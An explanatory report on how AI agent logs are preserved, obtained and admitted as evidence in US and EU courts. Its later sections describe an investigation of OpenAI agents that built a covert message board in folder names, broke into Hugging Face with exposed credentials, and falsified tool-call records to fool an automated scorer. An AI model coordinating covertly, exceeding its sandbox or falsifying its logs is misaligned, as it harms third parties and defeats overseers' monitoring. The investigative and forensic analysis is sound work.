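Suppose the shop wants to recover its losses from the harness maker in a US federal court. The shop's duty to preserve evidence starts once it seriously considers suing, perhaps on the day it discovers the deletion. The harness maker's duty may start only when the shop's letter arrives. If the transcript is scheduled to be deleted after 30 days and the shop's lawyer writes three weeks after the run, nine days remain to save it.

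A developer's duty to preserve logs can begin before the injured party knows of any injury. OpenAI had documented its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. Under the US test, it could arguably have foreseen a claim throughout those weeks.

Once a company has a duty to preserve evidence, it issues a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting material that may be relevant. In the shop's case, a hold that covered only the transcript would miss much of the evidence.

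| What to hold | Who has it in the shop's case | What could destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, prompts and any written reasoning | The engineer's computer; the model developer | Automatic deletion |
| Exact versions of the model and harness, with their settings | The harness maker; the model developer | An automatic update; the model's retirement |
| Permissions, and the name and scope of each credential | The shop; the database host | An administrator narrowing the credential after the incident |
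| The approval log and the screen the engineer saw | The engineer's computer; the harness maker | A redesign of the screen |
| The runbook and its edit history | The shop | An employee correcting the address |
| A snapshot of the database, and the host's own logs | The database host | A restoration from backup; routine log deletion |

Several of these threats are sensible repairs. The shop should replace the dangerous credential and get its orders back quickly, but it should first copy the old settings and the damaged database, which might take an hour.

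An email asking staff to keep their files does not stop software that deletes data on a timer, so someone also has to change the retention setting. Subject to Inquiry recommends that hold notices mention prompts, outputs and chat logs by name, because a standard notice about email and documents may not cover them. A company can comply with the retention periods that regulators set and still delete something it needed to keep for a lawsuit.

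The transcript survives a model update, but an investigator who wants to rerun a step needs the model version that produced it. Customers cannot download most commercial models, so the shop can only record the exact version and ask the developer to keep it available. The developer generally has no duty to agree unless it expects to be sued itself or is bound by a contract, a subpoena or a court order. The shop may not know which version it used if its harness requested the model by a general name that always points to the newest release.

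### What a court can do about lost logs

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) deals with electronic information that a party should have kept and lost. Before 2015, federal appeals courts applied very different standards. The drafters' note, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, explains that litigants were spending too much on preservation out of fear of severe sanctions. The current rule takes a judge through five questions:

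1. **Was there a duty to preserve the information?** The rule does not reach anything that disappeared before litigation was foreseeable.
2. **Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?** The drafters did not expect perfection.
3. **Can anyone restore or replace it?** If another copy exists, the rule authorises no measures.
4. **Did the loss harm another party's case?** If so, the judge may order measures that are no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the missing log.
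5. **Did the party intend to deprive another party of the information in the lawsuit?** Only then may the judge presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment by default.

Allman (2024) describes the last requirement as "specific intent". Even gross carelessness does not satisfy it. A judge who finds intent does not need to find harm separately under the fourth question.

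If the shop forgot to stop the 30-day deletion but the model developer still had the conversation, the inquiry would end at the third question. If both copies were gone, the harness maker could ask for a remedy in proportion to what was lost. The shop would risk severe sanctions only if it lost the logs on purpose, for example if a manager left the deletion running after the lawyer's warning because he wanted the 40,000-row count to disappear. People seldom write such motives down, so judges usually have to infer them from what the party deleted, what it saved and when.

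*Amended Rule 37(e)* quotes the chair of the drafting subcommittee, who hoped the rule would encourage reasonable preservation and deter deliberate loss. The rule does little to encourage good logging, because it applies only to records that existed and were lost. A harness maker that never saved the wording of its approval prompts faces no consequences under the rule, while a competitor that saved the wording and then lost it might. This is a perverse result for agents, whose most useful records are often optional. Companies still have a reason to keep these records, however, since a company with no record of its approval screen will struggle to prove that the screen named the database.

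### Reaching records that a supplier holds

Rule 34 lets one party request documents and data in another party's "possession, custody, or control". A party controls records on someone else's servers if it has a legal right to get them, and some courts also accept a practical ability to get them. If the shop's contract allows it to export the database host's logs, the shop will probably have to export them when the harness maker requests them.

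Subject to Inquiry points out that a company that merely licenses an AI tool has less control over the tool's data than OpenAI had over its own chat logs. A shop that licenses such a tool, for instance, probably could not obtain the model developer's internal monitoring records on request, and a court would be unlikely to blame the shop if those records were lost.

If the database host is not part of the lawsuit, either side can subpoena it under Rule 45. ComplexDiscovery notes that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, can restrict direct requests to an operator for its users' records. The shop avoids most of that difficulty by requesting its own account's data as a customer. An outsider such as the Philadelphia police has no account or contract, and would have to sue or persuade the developer to cooperate.

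### What *In re OpenAI* decided about chat logs

Rule 26 allows a party to obtain information relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the information would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit.

Courts have applied these tests to AI records most fully in the copyright lawsuits that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, now combined in a federal court in New York. In January 2025 the news organisations told the court that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT conversations that might show copying of their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

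By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve the logs without an order, and the news organisations had argued that many chats had been deleted. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, therefore directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law called for it. Three days later, Wang denied OpenAI's motion to reconsider but left the company free to file it again.

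OpenAI's general duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved the following month. The order had lasted about four and a half months and covered the deleted chats of ordinary users around the world. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue saving chats from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified.

The May order supports the point lawyers often cite it for, that a routine deletion schedule is no excuse. But the judge turned to a broad order only after OpenAI had failed to commit to a narrower one. A harness maker that can isolate one customer's run, and the runs on the same software version that week, should be able to offer to preserve far less. The shop should ask for that early, because a specific request is harder to resist than a demand for everything.

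The next dispute was about which conversations OpenAI had to produce. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations that involved the news organisations' work and produce only those. Wang ordered it to produce 20 million de-identified conversations in full, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that the rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

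Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains the reasoning. Conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Wang considered users' privacy sufficiently protected because OpenAI had removed identifying details, a court order limited how the parties could use the material, and the sample of 20 million logs was small (at most 0.2%) beside the tens of billions that the company held.

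The decision matters to agent cases mainly because it rejected a search designed by the party that held the logs. The shop, for example, would need the whole run. A search for error messages would find nothing, since the agent reported success, and a search for "production" might find the deletion but miss the runbook, which listed the address as "staging".

The news organisations also sought sanctions over deleted chats and wanted OpenAI to retrieve potentially millions of them, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026). Retrieval is a natural first step under Rule 37(e), because a judge cannot impose the rule's measures for information that can still be restored.

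### The logs the New York Times kept back

OpenAI and Microsoft, in turn, asked for every prompt and answer from ChatExplorer, an internal tool through which New York Times staff use OpenAI's models. Wang denied the request in September 2025 in her *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (2025).

The companies argued that the logs would show journalists using the models in creative and lawful ways. Wang answered that fair use depends on what OpenAI did with the newspaper's articles, not on how the newspaper used OpenAI's product. Nobody disputed that its staff used the tool for other tasks, so their chats would at best confirm an agreed fact. The companies also argued that the logs bore on whether OpenAI's models have substantial lawful uses. This failed partly because a newspaper cannot infringe its own copyright, so its chats could not show the balance between lawful and unlawful use.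 Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Won’t Order Production Of NYT’s AI Chat Usage* (2025) reports that reviewing and producing the logs would have cost nearly $1 million and taken three months.

OpenAI also alleged that the newspaper had failed to keep about five months of the logs, from November 2023 to March 2024. The newspaper had made the tool generally available to its employees on 13 December 2023, two weeks before it sued. OpenAI asked to question a company representative about the allegation for four hours. Wang refused that too, because OpenAI had not shown that the discovery was relevant or proportionate. Her refusal does not establish that the newspaper preserved its logs properly. A claimant that adopts an AI tool shortly before suing should include the tool in its legal hold from the first day.

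An agent's run would pass the relevance test more easily than either set of chats, because the run is the conduct in dispute. Requests for other runs would be harder to decide. Suppose the shop asked how often other customers had approved a deletion within five seconds on the same screen, to show that the screen encouraged hasty approvals. The order for 20 million chats supports giving the shop a de-identified sample of those runs. The harness maker could use Wang's reasoning about ChatExplorer to argue that a table of approval times would be enough, without anyone's commands or data. The table would be a good compromise, provided the shop could check how the harness maker compiled it.

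The harness maker might in turn demand all the engineer's past conversations with the agent. Most would be as irrelevant as the newspaper's chats, but his earlier approvals of destructive commands could show whether he usually read the approval prompts.

ComplexDiscovery cites an order in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* that treated prompts as material a court can reach. A similar order in the Conservation Law Foundation's case against Shell was on hold pending review by the district court. ComplexDiscovery also describes a June 2026 order in *Schulte v. LinkedIn Corp.*, where a party had used generative AI to find documents for the other side. The court declined to order further checks of the method because nobody had pointed to a specific gap in the results. If courts treat searches of agent transcripts the same way, the shop would need to identify something missing, such as a call that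 appears in the database host's log but not in the harness maker's production. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed a set of relevant runs, so some checking is justified even before anyone finds a gap.

### Privilege after an incident

Two protections allow a party to withhold relevant material. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither covers a log written during ordinary work, so the shop could not withhold the original transcript by sending it to a lawyer. It is uncertain whether either protection covers what people ask an AI system afterwards.

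In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. After learning of the investigation, the defendant had used the chatbot on his own initiative to develop defence arguments, and he later gave the results to his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy terms, and that sending existing documents to a lawyer does not make them privileged. He rejected the work-product claim because the lawyers had not asked for the material. He suggested that the answer might differ if a lawyer had told the client to use the tool.

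A court in Michigan reached the opposite result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, where it protected the AI materials of a plaintiff who had no lawyer. ComplexDiscovery calls the two decisions a split.

*Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, a Colorado employment case decided in March 2026, suggests that the gap is narrower than it looks. The magistrate judge also protected a self-represented plaintiff's work with AI. The federal civil rules cover material that a party prepares for litigation, whether or not a lawyer requested it, whereas Heppner was a criminal defendant with lawyers. The judge still required the plaintiff to name the AI tool he had used with the employer's confidential documents, and barred further uploads of such documents to tools whose providers could train on them or share them.

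All three cases involve people preparing a legal argument with a chatbot, not an agent's record of its own actions, but they are relevant to what the shop's engineer does next. If he asks a chatbot that evening whether he is to blame, the harness maker may well obtain the answer. The shop's claim to protection would be stronger if its lawyer directed the investigation and staff used a tool whose contract kept their inputs confidential. That protection would cover the lawyer's analysis and the questions asked to prepare it, but the other side could still obtain the runbook, the row count and the approval time.

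### Getting the log admitted as evidence

A party that has obtained a log still has to get it admitted into evidence. The opposing party is likely to object that the log is hearsay and that nobody has shown it to be what the party offering it claims.

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so an entry that software writes automatically usually isn't hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had placed automatically at a set of coordinates was not hearsay, but explained that a marker placed and labelled by hand would be. The log of an agent's run contains both kinds of entry, such as the database's automatic count of deleted rows and a note the engineer typed beside it, which would be his own statement.

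Rule 803(6) admits many such human statements as business records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied its information, at about the time it happened, and the business must make and keep such records as a regular part of its work. A custodian can confirm this in person or in a written certificate. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy. A report that staff write after the deletion is unlikely to qualify. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a railway's accident report was not a business record because its main use was in litigation.

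ComplexDiscovery considers a broader objection through an imagined debate between a student and a tutor. The student argues that an agent's log is the first draft of its operator's defence, since the operator chose what to record. A company that logs who approved an action, but not how long they looked, can later prove the approval while concealing that it was rushed. The tutor replies that most logging choices serve debugging and cost, and the student has to drop the accusation about motive. The student's remaining point is that logs are designed, so the other side should also ask for the design. In the shop's case, that means the logging settings and a list of the fields the harness could have recorded.

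Authentication sets a low bar. The party needs enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is, and three provisions are particularly useful for logs:

- **Rule 901(b)(9)** accepts evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. An engineer from the harness maker might explain how the program writes an entry for each tool call.
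- **Rule 902(13)** allows a qualified person to give that explanation in a written certificate, so that nobody has to testify unless the other side raises a genuine challenge.
- **Rule 902(14)** does the same for copies. An expert certifies that the copy and the original have the same hash.

A certificate under Rule 902(14) shows only that the expert's copy matches the engineer's disk as it was when copied. If the engineer had changed the approval entry before then, the hashes of the disk and the copy would still match. To rule out an earlier edit, the shop would need a hash that an outside party had held since the day of the run.

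A certificate about the system does not settle whether a particular entry is correct. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) repeats an older official comment that the other side can still argue that a certified computer output is unreliable. For example, Joshi's harness recorded a running command as aborted. A certificate from the harness's maker could be used to introduce that false entry as evidence, even if it truthfully described how the program worked.

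The best route therefore depends on what each piece of evidence is supposed to prove.

| Evidence in the shop's case | What the shop wants to prove | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| The database host's log | The command deleted 40,000 rows from production | A certificate from the host under Rule 902(13) |
| A copy of the transcript | What the model received and requested | Rule 902(14) for the copy; Rule 901(b)(9) or 902(13) for the logging system |
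| The runbook | The agent received the wrong address | An employee who can identify the file; no hearsay problem, because the shop is not claiming the address was right |
| An employee's timeline of the incident | The order of events | The employee's own testimony |
| The agent's later explanation | Why it continued after step 7 | Uncertain: the transcript can prove what the agent wrote, but not that it was true |
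| An AI tool's analysis of the run | Which step caused the loss | An expert witness who can defend the method |

### Proposed Rule 707

The last two rows raise a question the federal judiciary has not resolved. Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to that conclusion.

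The judiciary's evidence committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025. On 7 May 2026 it decided not to advance the proposal and revised the draft instead. The revised version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would require advance notice to the other side. Furman, the committee's chair, reports that some commenters saw no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

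The committee planned to consult technical experts in the autumn, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* refers to a symposium scheduled for October on whether any rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Planning a case around Rule 707 would be unwise because it is not law.

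The draft covers AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, so it would not apply to most of an agent's log. An entry showing that the agent sent a deletion command is a record of an event, like a door's record of a key card. The draft would cover an AI investigator's conclusion that step 3 caused the loss, because that is an opinion. The agent's own apology is harder to classify, since it combines an account of events with a theory about their cause.

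The committee's explanatory note would still help anyone questioning an AI investigator. It suggests that judges consider which records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

Two other possible rule changes could affect logs. One is to repeal Rule 901(b)(9), because the rule blurs the difference between a genuine record and a reliable one. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* notes a committee memo's warning that repeal could complicate the proof of simple machine-generated evidence, which would include much of a tool-call log. The other is a draft rule on deepfakes. Its definition includes AI-generated text, so it could cover a forged transcript. A party alleging forgery would first need evidence of it, and the other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely genuine than not. The committee is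 holding this draft in reserve. Only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported dealing with deepfake issues.

### Disclosure under the EU's product liability rules

Most European courts give parties much less access to each other's files than American courts do. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 narrows that difference for people harmed by defective products and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

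Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The defendant can obtain evidence from the claimant in a similar way. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also order a party to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form. This power could matter a great deal in cases involving agents, because a claimant might not be able to understand thousands of raw log entries with unexplained field names.

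Under Article 10, the claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, however, the court must presume that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut this presumption, and the claimant still has to prove the damage and, in general, the causal link.

This is a stronger threat than Rule 37(e) because the claimant does not have to prove that the defendant meant to hide anything. But it applies to evidence the defendant still has, and the directive is less clear about logs that a company deleted before anyone complained. A claimant in that position could use a different presumption. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

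The directive also discourages companies from failing to create logs, which the American rule does not punish. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. One example in the directive's recitals is a product that can't log its operation as the law requires. Most business agents face no legal logging requirement yet, so this presumption will matter first for high-risk systems.

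The shop, which lost 40,000 orders, could not use any of this against the harness maker, because only individuals can claim under the directive and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The shop would have to rely on its contract and on national rules of procedure. By contrast, someone whose personal agent erased their family photographs could ask a court for the agent's log.

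## Checking whether the record is complete and true

Anyone who obtains an agent's log still has to check whether any entries are missing and whether the rest are accurate. The shop could check its ten-step run by hand. Three researchers had far more to check in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI let them examine transcripts of agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

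### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to use a specific flaw to break into a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from this group. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. All the agents had access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and they discovered they could leave messages there by writing text into folder names. About 1,200 agents used this message board,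 and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they used credentials exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on its production servers and copy private data and code.

The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. This belief gave them a reason to falsify the transcripts, which investigators later relied on.

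### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how they reconstructed these events. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

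The investigators had much less at first. On their first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and later about 200 more. It had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address and the names of the flaws the agents used. The full copy of the board arrived late on the last day, and they wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

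For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the two models involved, dated 7 to 13 July, that contained the message board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This rule was better because it did not depend on anyone's theory of the attack. A search for intrusion steps would find agents that broke into servers but could easily miss those that organised the work. The judge in the copyright litigation had a similar reason for rejecting OpenAI's proposal to search its chat logs and produce only the matches.

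The investigators then traced messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them. A message showed only a folder name, often a cryptic one, while the matching transcript showed what its author was trying to do. Tracing also showed which agents directed others, including one that had inherited the notes of the board's founder and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that led back to it.

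### Sampling for missing activity

The investigators needed to know how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and they couldn't measure that from the surviving transcripts alone. The message board was a separate record of the same events. Each message must have come from an agent's action, so a message with no matching action in the transcripts revealed a gap.

The investigators first tried this in August with the set of about 285 transcripts. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, 15 concerned Hugging Face, and they could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced only a quarter of them. Allowing for some missed matches, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to study a larger set.

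They repeated the test with the larger set and a new sample of 100 messages, leaving out files. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each message.

- It found the exact action for 93 messages.
- It identified a likely author for about six more, but not the action. (The investigators' text gives six, while their table lists seven and adds up to 101.)
- It found no author for one.

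Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained slightly over 90% of it. They give no margins of error, but anyone can calculate them from the sample.

Suppose a share p of all messages has no author in the transcripts. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 100 times. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

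`(1 − p)^100 = 0.05`

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03`

A sample of 100 with no misses therefore puts the upper limit near 3%. If more than 3% of messages lacked an author, fewer than one sample in twenty would look this clean. The limit rises with each miss:

| Misses in 100 | Best estimate of the missing share | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1 (no author found) | 1% | 4.7% |
| 7 (no exact action found) | 7% | 12.7% |

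With one miss, the sample supports the claim that the agents in the set wrote at least 95.3% of the messages. "Well over 95%" fairly describes the best estimate of 99%, but it is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support. For the actions, the best estimate is 93%, and the sample supports a minimum of only about 87%.

The limit depends on the size of the sample and barely on the size of the board. To bring it down to 1%, an investigator would need a sample of about 300 messages with no misses, whether the board held 70,000 messages or seven million.

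The board held about 63,000 messages other than files, so even 4.7% would be almost 3,000 messages, and one of them could contain a crucial instruction. The test also doesn't cover agents that never wrote on the board, and it assumes the AI agent matched messages correctly. False matches would make the record look more complete than it was, and missed matches would make it look less complete.

A company like the shop could use the same method on its routine logs. It could choose 100 deletions at random from the database host's log and look for the tool call behind each one in the harness's log. A deletion with no matching tool call might come from a nightly script that uses the same credential, or it might be an agent's action that the harness never recorded. The sample has to come from the host's log because a sample from the harness's log can't include actions the harness didn't record.

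### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for places where the time appeared in a transcript by chance, such as when an agent ran a command that prints the date or received a web page stamped with the current time. Often, these timestamps appeared only because the agents had internet access that OpenAI had not intended.

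Between two known times, the investigators assumed that each entry in the transcript took equally long. If entry a has time t(a) and entry b has time t(b), the estimate for an entry k between them is:

`t(k) = t(a) + (k − a) / (b − a) × (t(b) − t(a))`

For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:10 at entry 200, the estimate for entry 150 would be 14:05. A slow command between the two readings would make that estimate inaccurate.

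The method was tested by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually had other known times close to it.

OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the investigators already had times from the transcript, which were accurate to within seconds. Their times for the other ten were estimates, which were accurate to within a few minutes. This check is useful because the exact times came from outside the transcripts, but ten estimates is a small sample. By the same formula as before, finding no serious errors in ten estimates puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious errors at about 26%.

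Another comparison, with OpenAI's published table of events, shows agreement on the timing of two events. The investigators put the agents' discovery of working credentials at around 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI's table gives 09:41. For the first command that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers, the investigators give about 16:00 on 11 July, and the table gives 16:07. This is encouraging, but the two sources are not fully independent, since the investigators relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details.

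Two reports can also disagree about what an event was. OpenAI's table lists the first write to the new message board at 16:01 on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues put the first message at about 23:00 and explain that the agent that wrote it had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create folders, and had made several as tests. The earlier entry is probably one of those tests. Whether that folder was a message depends on whether the agent meant others to read it. Its creation time doesn't show this, and the best evidence is the agent's written reasoning.

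Estimates like these can put the main events of a three-day attack in order, but they would be too imprecise to show that the shop's engineer approved a deletion within four seconds.

### Known gaps

Some of the missing activity had identifiable causes.

| Gap | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Container resets | The isolated environment in which an agent worked sometimes returned to an earlier state, erasing recent entries from the transcript and from the agent's own memory |
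| Truncated runs | Three sampled messages appeared between 30 minutes and about 3.5 hours after their authors' transcripts ended |
| Other channels | Agents also communicated through other parts of Artifactory, an outside file service and Hugging Face datasets |
| Late collection | OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory |

After a reset, one agent found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. The transcript alone would have given little sign that anything was missing. The investigators estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Their first estimate was 7.5%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for lowering it and part of the method, so readers cannot check the figure.

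OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory. The investigators found this plausible but did not examine it carefully. Their own scans suggested that other channels carried a small minority of the messages.

The late copy is harder to assess. According to OpenAI's table of events, agents had forged an administrator credential by the morning of 13 July, a week before the copy was made, so in principle they could have edited or deleted messages in it. The investigators saw agents try to do this but never succeed, and they consider significant changes unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them. But the investigators had no transcripts from the period after 13 July, in which OpenAI says agents compromised more of its systems.

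The record also has a gap before the attack. OpenAI set the start of the investigation period at 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. That day, OpenAI switched to a new, empty copy of Artifactory, which it told the investigators had erased an earlier message board. According to OpenAI's report, the company had preserved the old system's storage, so some of the earlier messages may survive, and another investigator should ask for them.

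### Falsified tool calls

An investigator can normally test an agent's explanation against the log of its tool calls. But in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, that log was partly false because the agent had arranged for it to show a command or result that differed from what had happened.

All the cases of falsification that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. One command, for instance, appeared to return a word that it could not have produced. The agents' written reasoning also revealed the falsification, because they discussed it openly. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Many also aimed to remove old entries from their transcripts, but the investigators found no case of one succeeding.

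The investigators could not rule out subtler falsifications. A good one is hard to detect, and a perfect one would leave no trace in the transcript. The AI system that searched for examples also missed some, including one by the agent that founded the message board. The investigators argue that crude tests are so far from perfect concealment that they would expect to have seen some intermediate attempts. This argument is reasonable but weaker than a direct check. The agents also shared their methods, so one could have moved quickly from a crude test to a good forgery.

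OpenAI's report appears to conflict with this finding. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but Wijk and colleagues say that falsified results appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a lower-level log that the agents could not alter, or if it meant only attempts to change old entries. Neither report explains the discrepancy. If there is a separate log, comparing it with the 96 transcripts would be the best available test for unnoticed forgeries.

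A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were false when the system wrote them. An investigator needs evidence from a machine the agent did not control. If the shop's transcript showed a count of 200 rows at step 7 and the database host's log showed 40,000, the shop would know that something had altered the result on its way to the transcript.

Outside evidence of this kind helped connect OpenAI to the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence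 of misbehaviour.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for the three investigators to read in six days. They gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in free computing credit. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

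The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and the investigators discovered them only by following up that search on their last visit. The investigators also ran out of time to read much of what the analysts produced, including most of the results on how the agents organised their joint projects.

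Bias was harder to correct than plain error. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

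GPT-5.6 Sol was also an interested party. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and it had cooperated with other agents in conduct it knew its developer did not want. The investigators found no sign that their analysts lied, but were not confident they would have noticed a lie.

AI review was still the right choice, because most of the transcripts would otherwise have gone unread. But it needs checks that do not depend on the same model. An investigator could give the passages to a model from another company, or hide some known cases among them and count how many the AI analysts find. People could also read a random sample of the passages the AI analysts had cleared. If they found nothing in 100 of these, they could conclude, again with 95% confidence, that the analysts had missed something in at most about 3% of the cleared passages.

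The investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but nobody could then restore an agent to an earlier moment, change what it saw and observe whether it still joined the attack. Encryption does not destroy a model, so OpenAI could still allow such experiments in a secure setting.

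### Who controlled the investigation

OpenAI decided whether the investigation would happen and which data it covered, and largely decided what the public could read. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, and excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company investigated and responded.

OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public, except for the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, which paraphrases some of the others. OpenAI also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and the investigators made edits in response. They state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.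 Readers can't check this, but disclosing redactions is much better than leaving them unmarked.

Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, object that the only people known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR to help. Platformer observes that OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail as it did. Some members of Congress have demanded more. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave OpenAI's chief executive until 1 October to answer 16 questions, midian182 reports in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

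Wijk and colleagues address part of this criticism in their report, acknowledging that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. These concerns affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They accepted no payment apart from the computing credit. METR says donations fund its work and its reports disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

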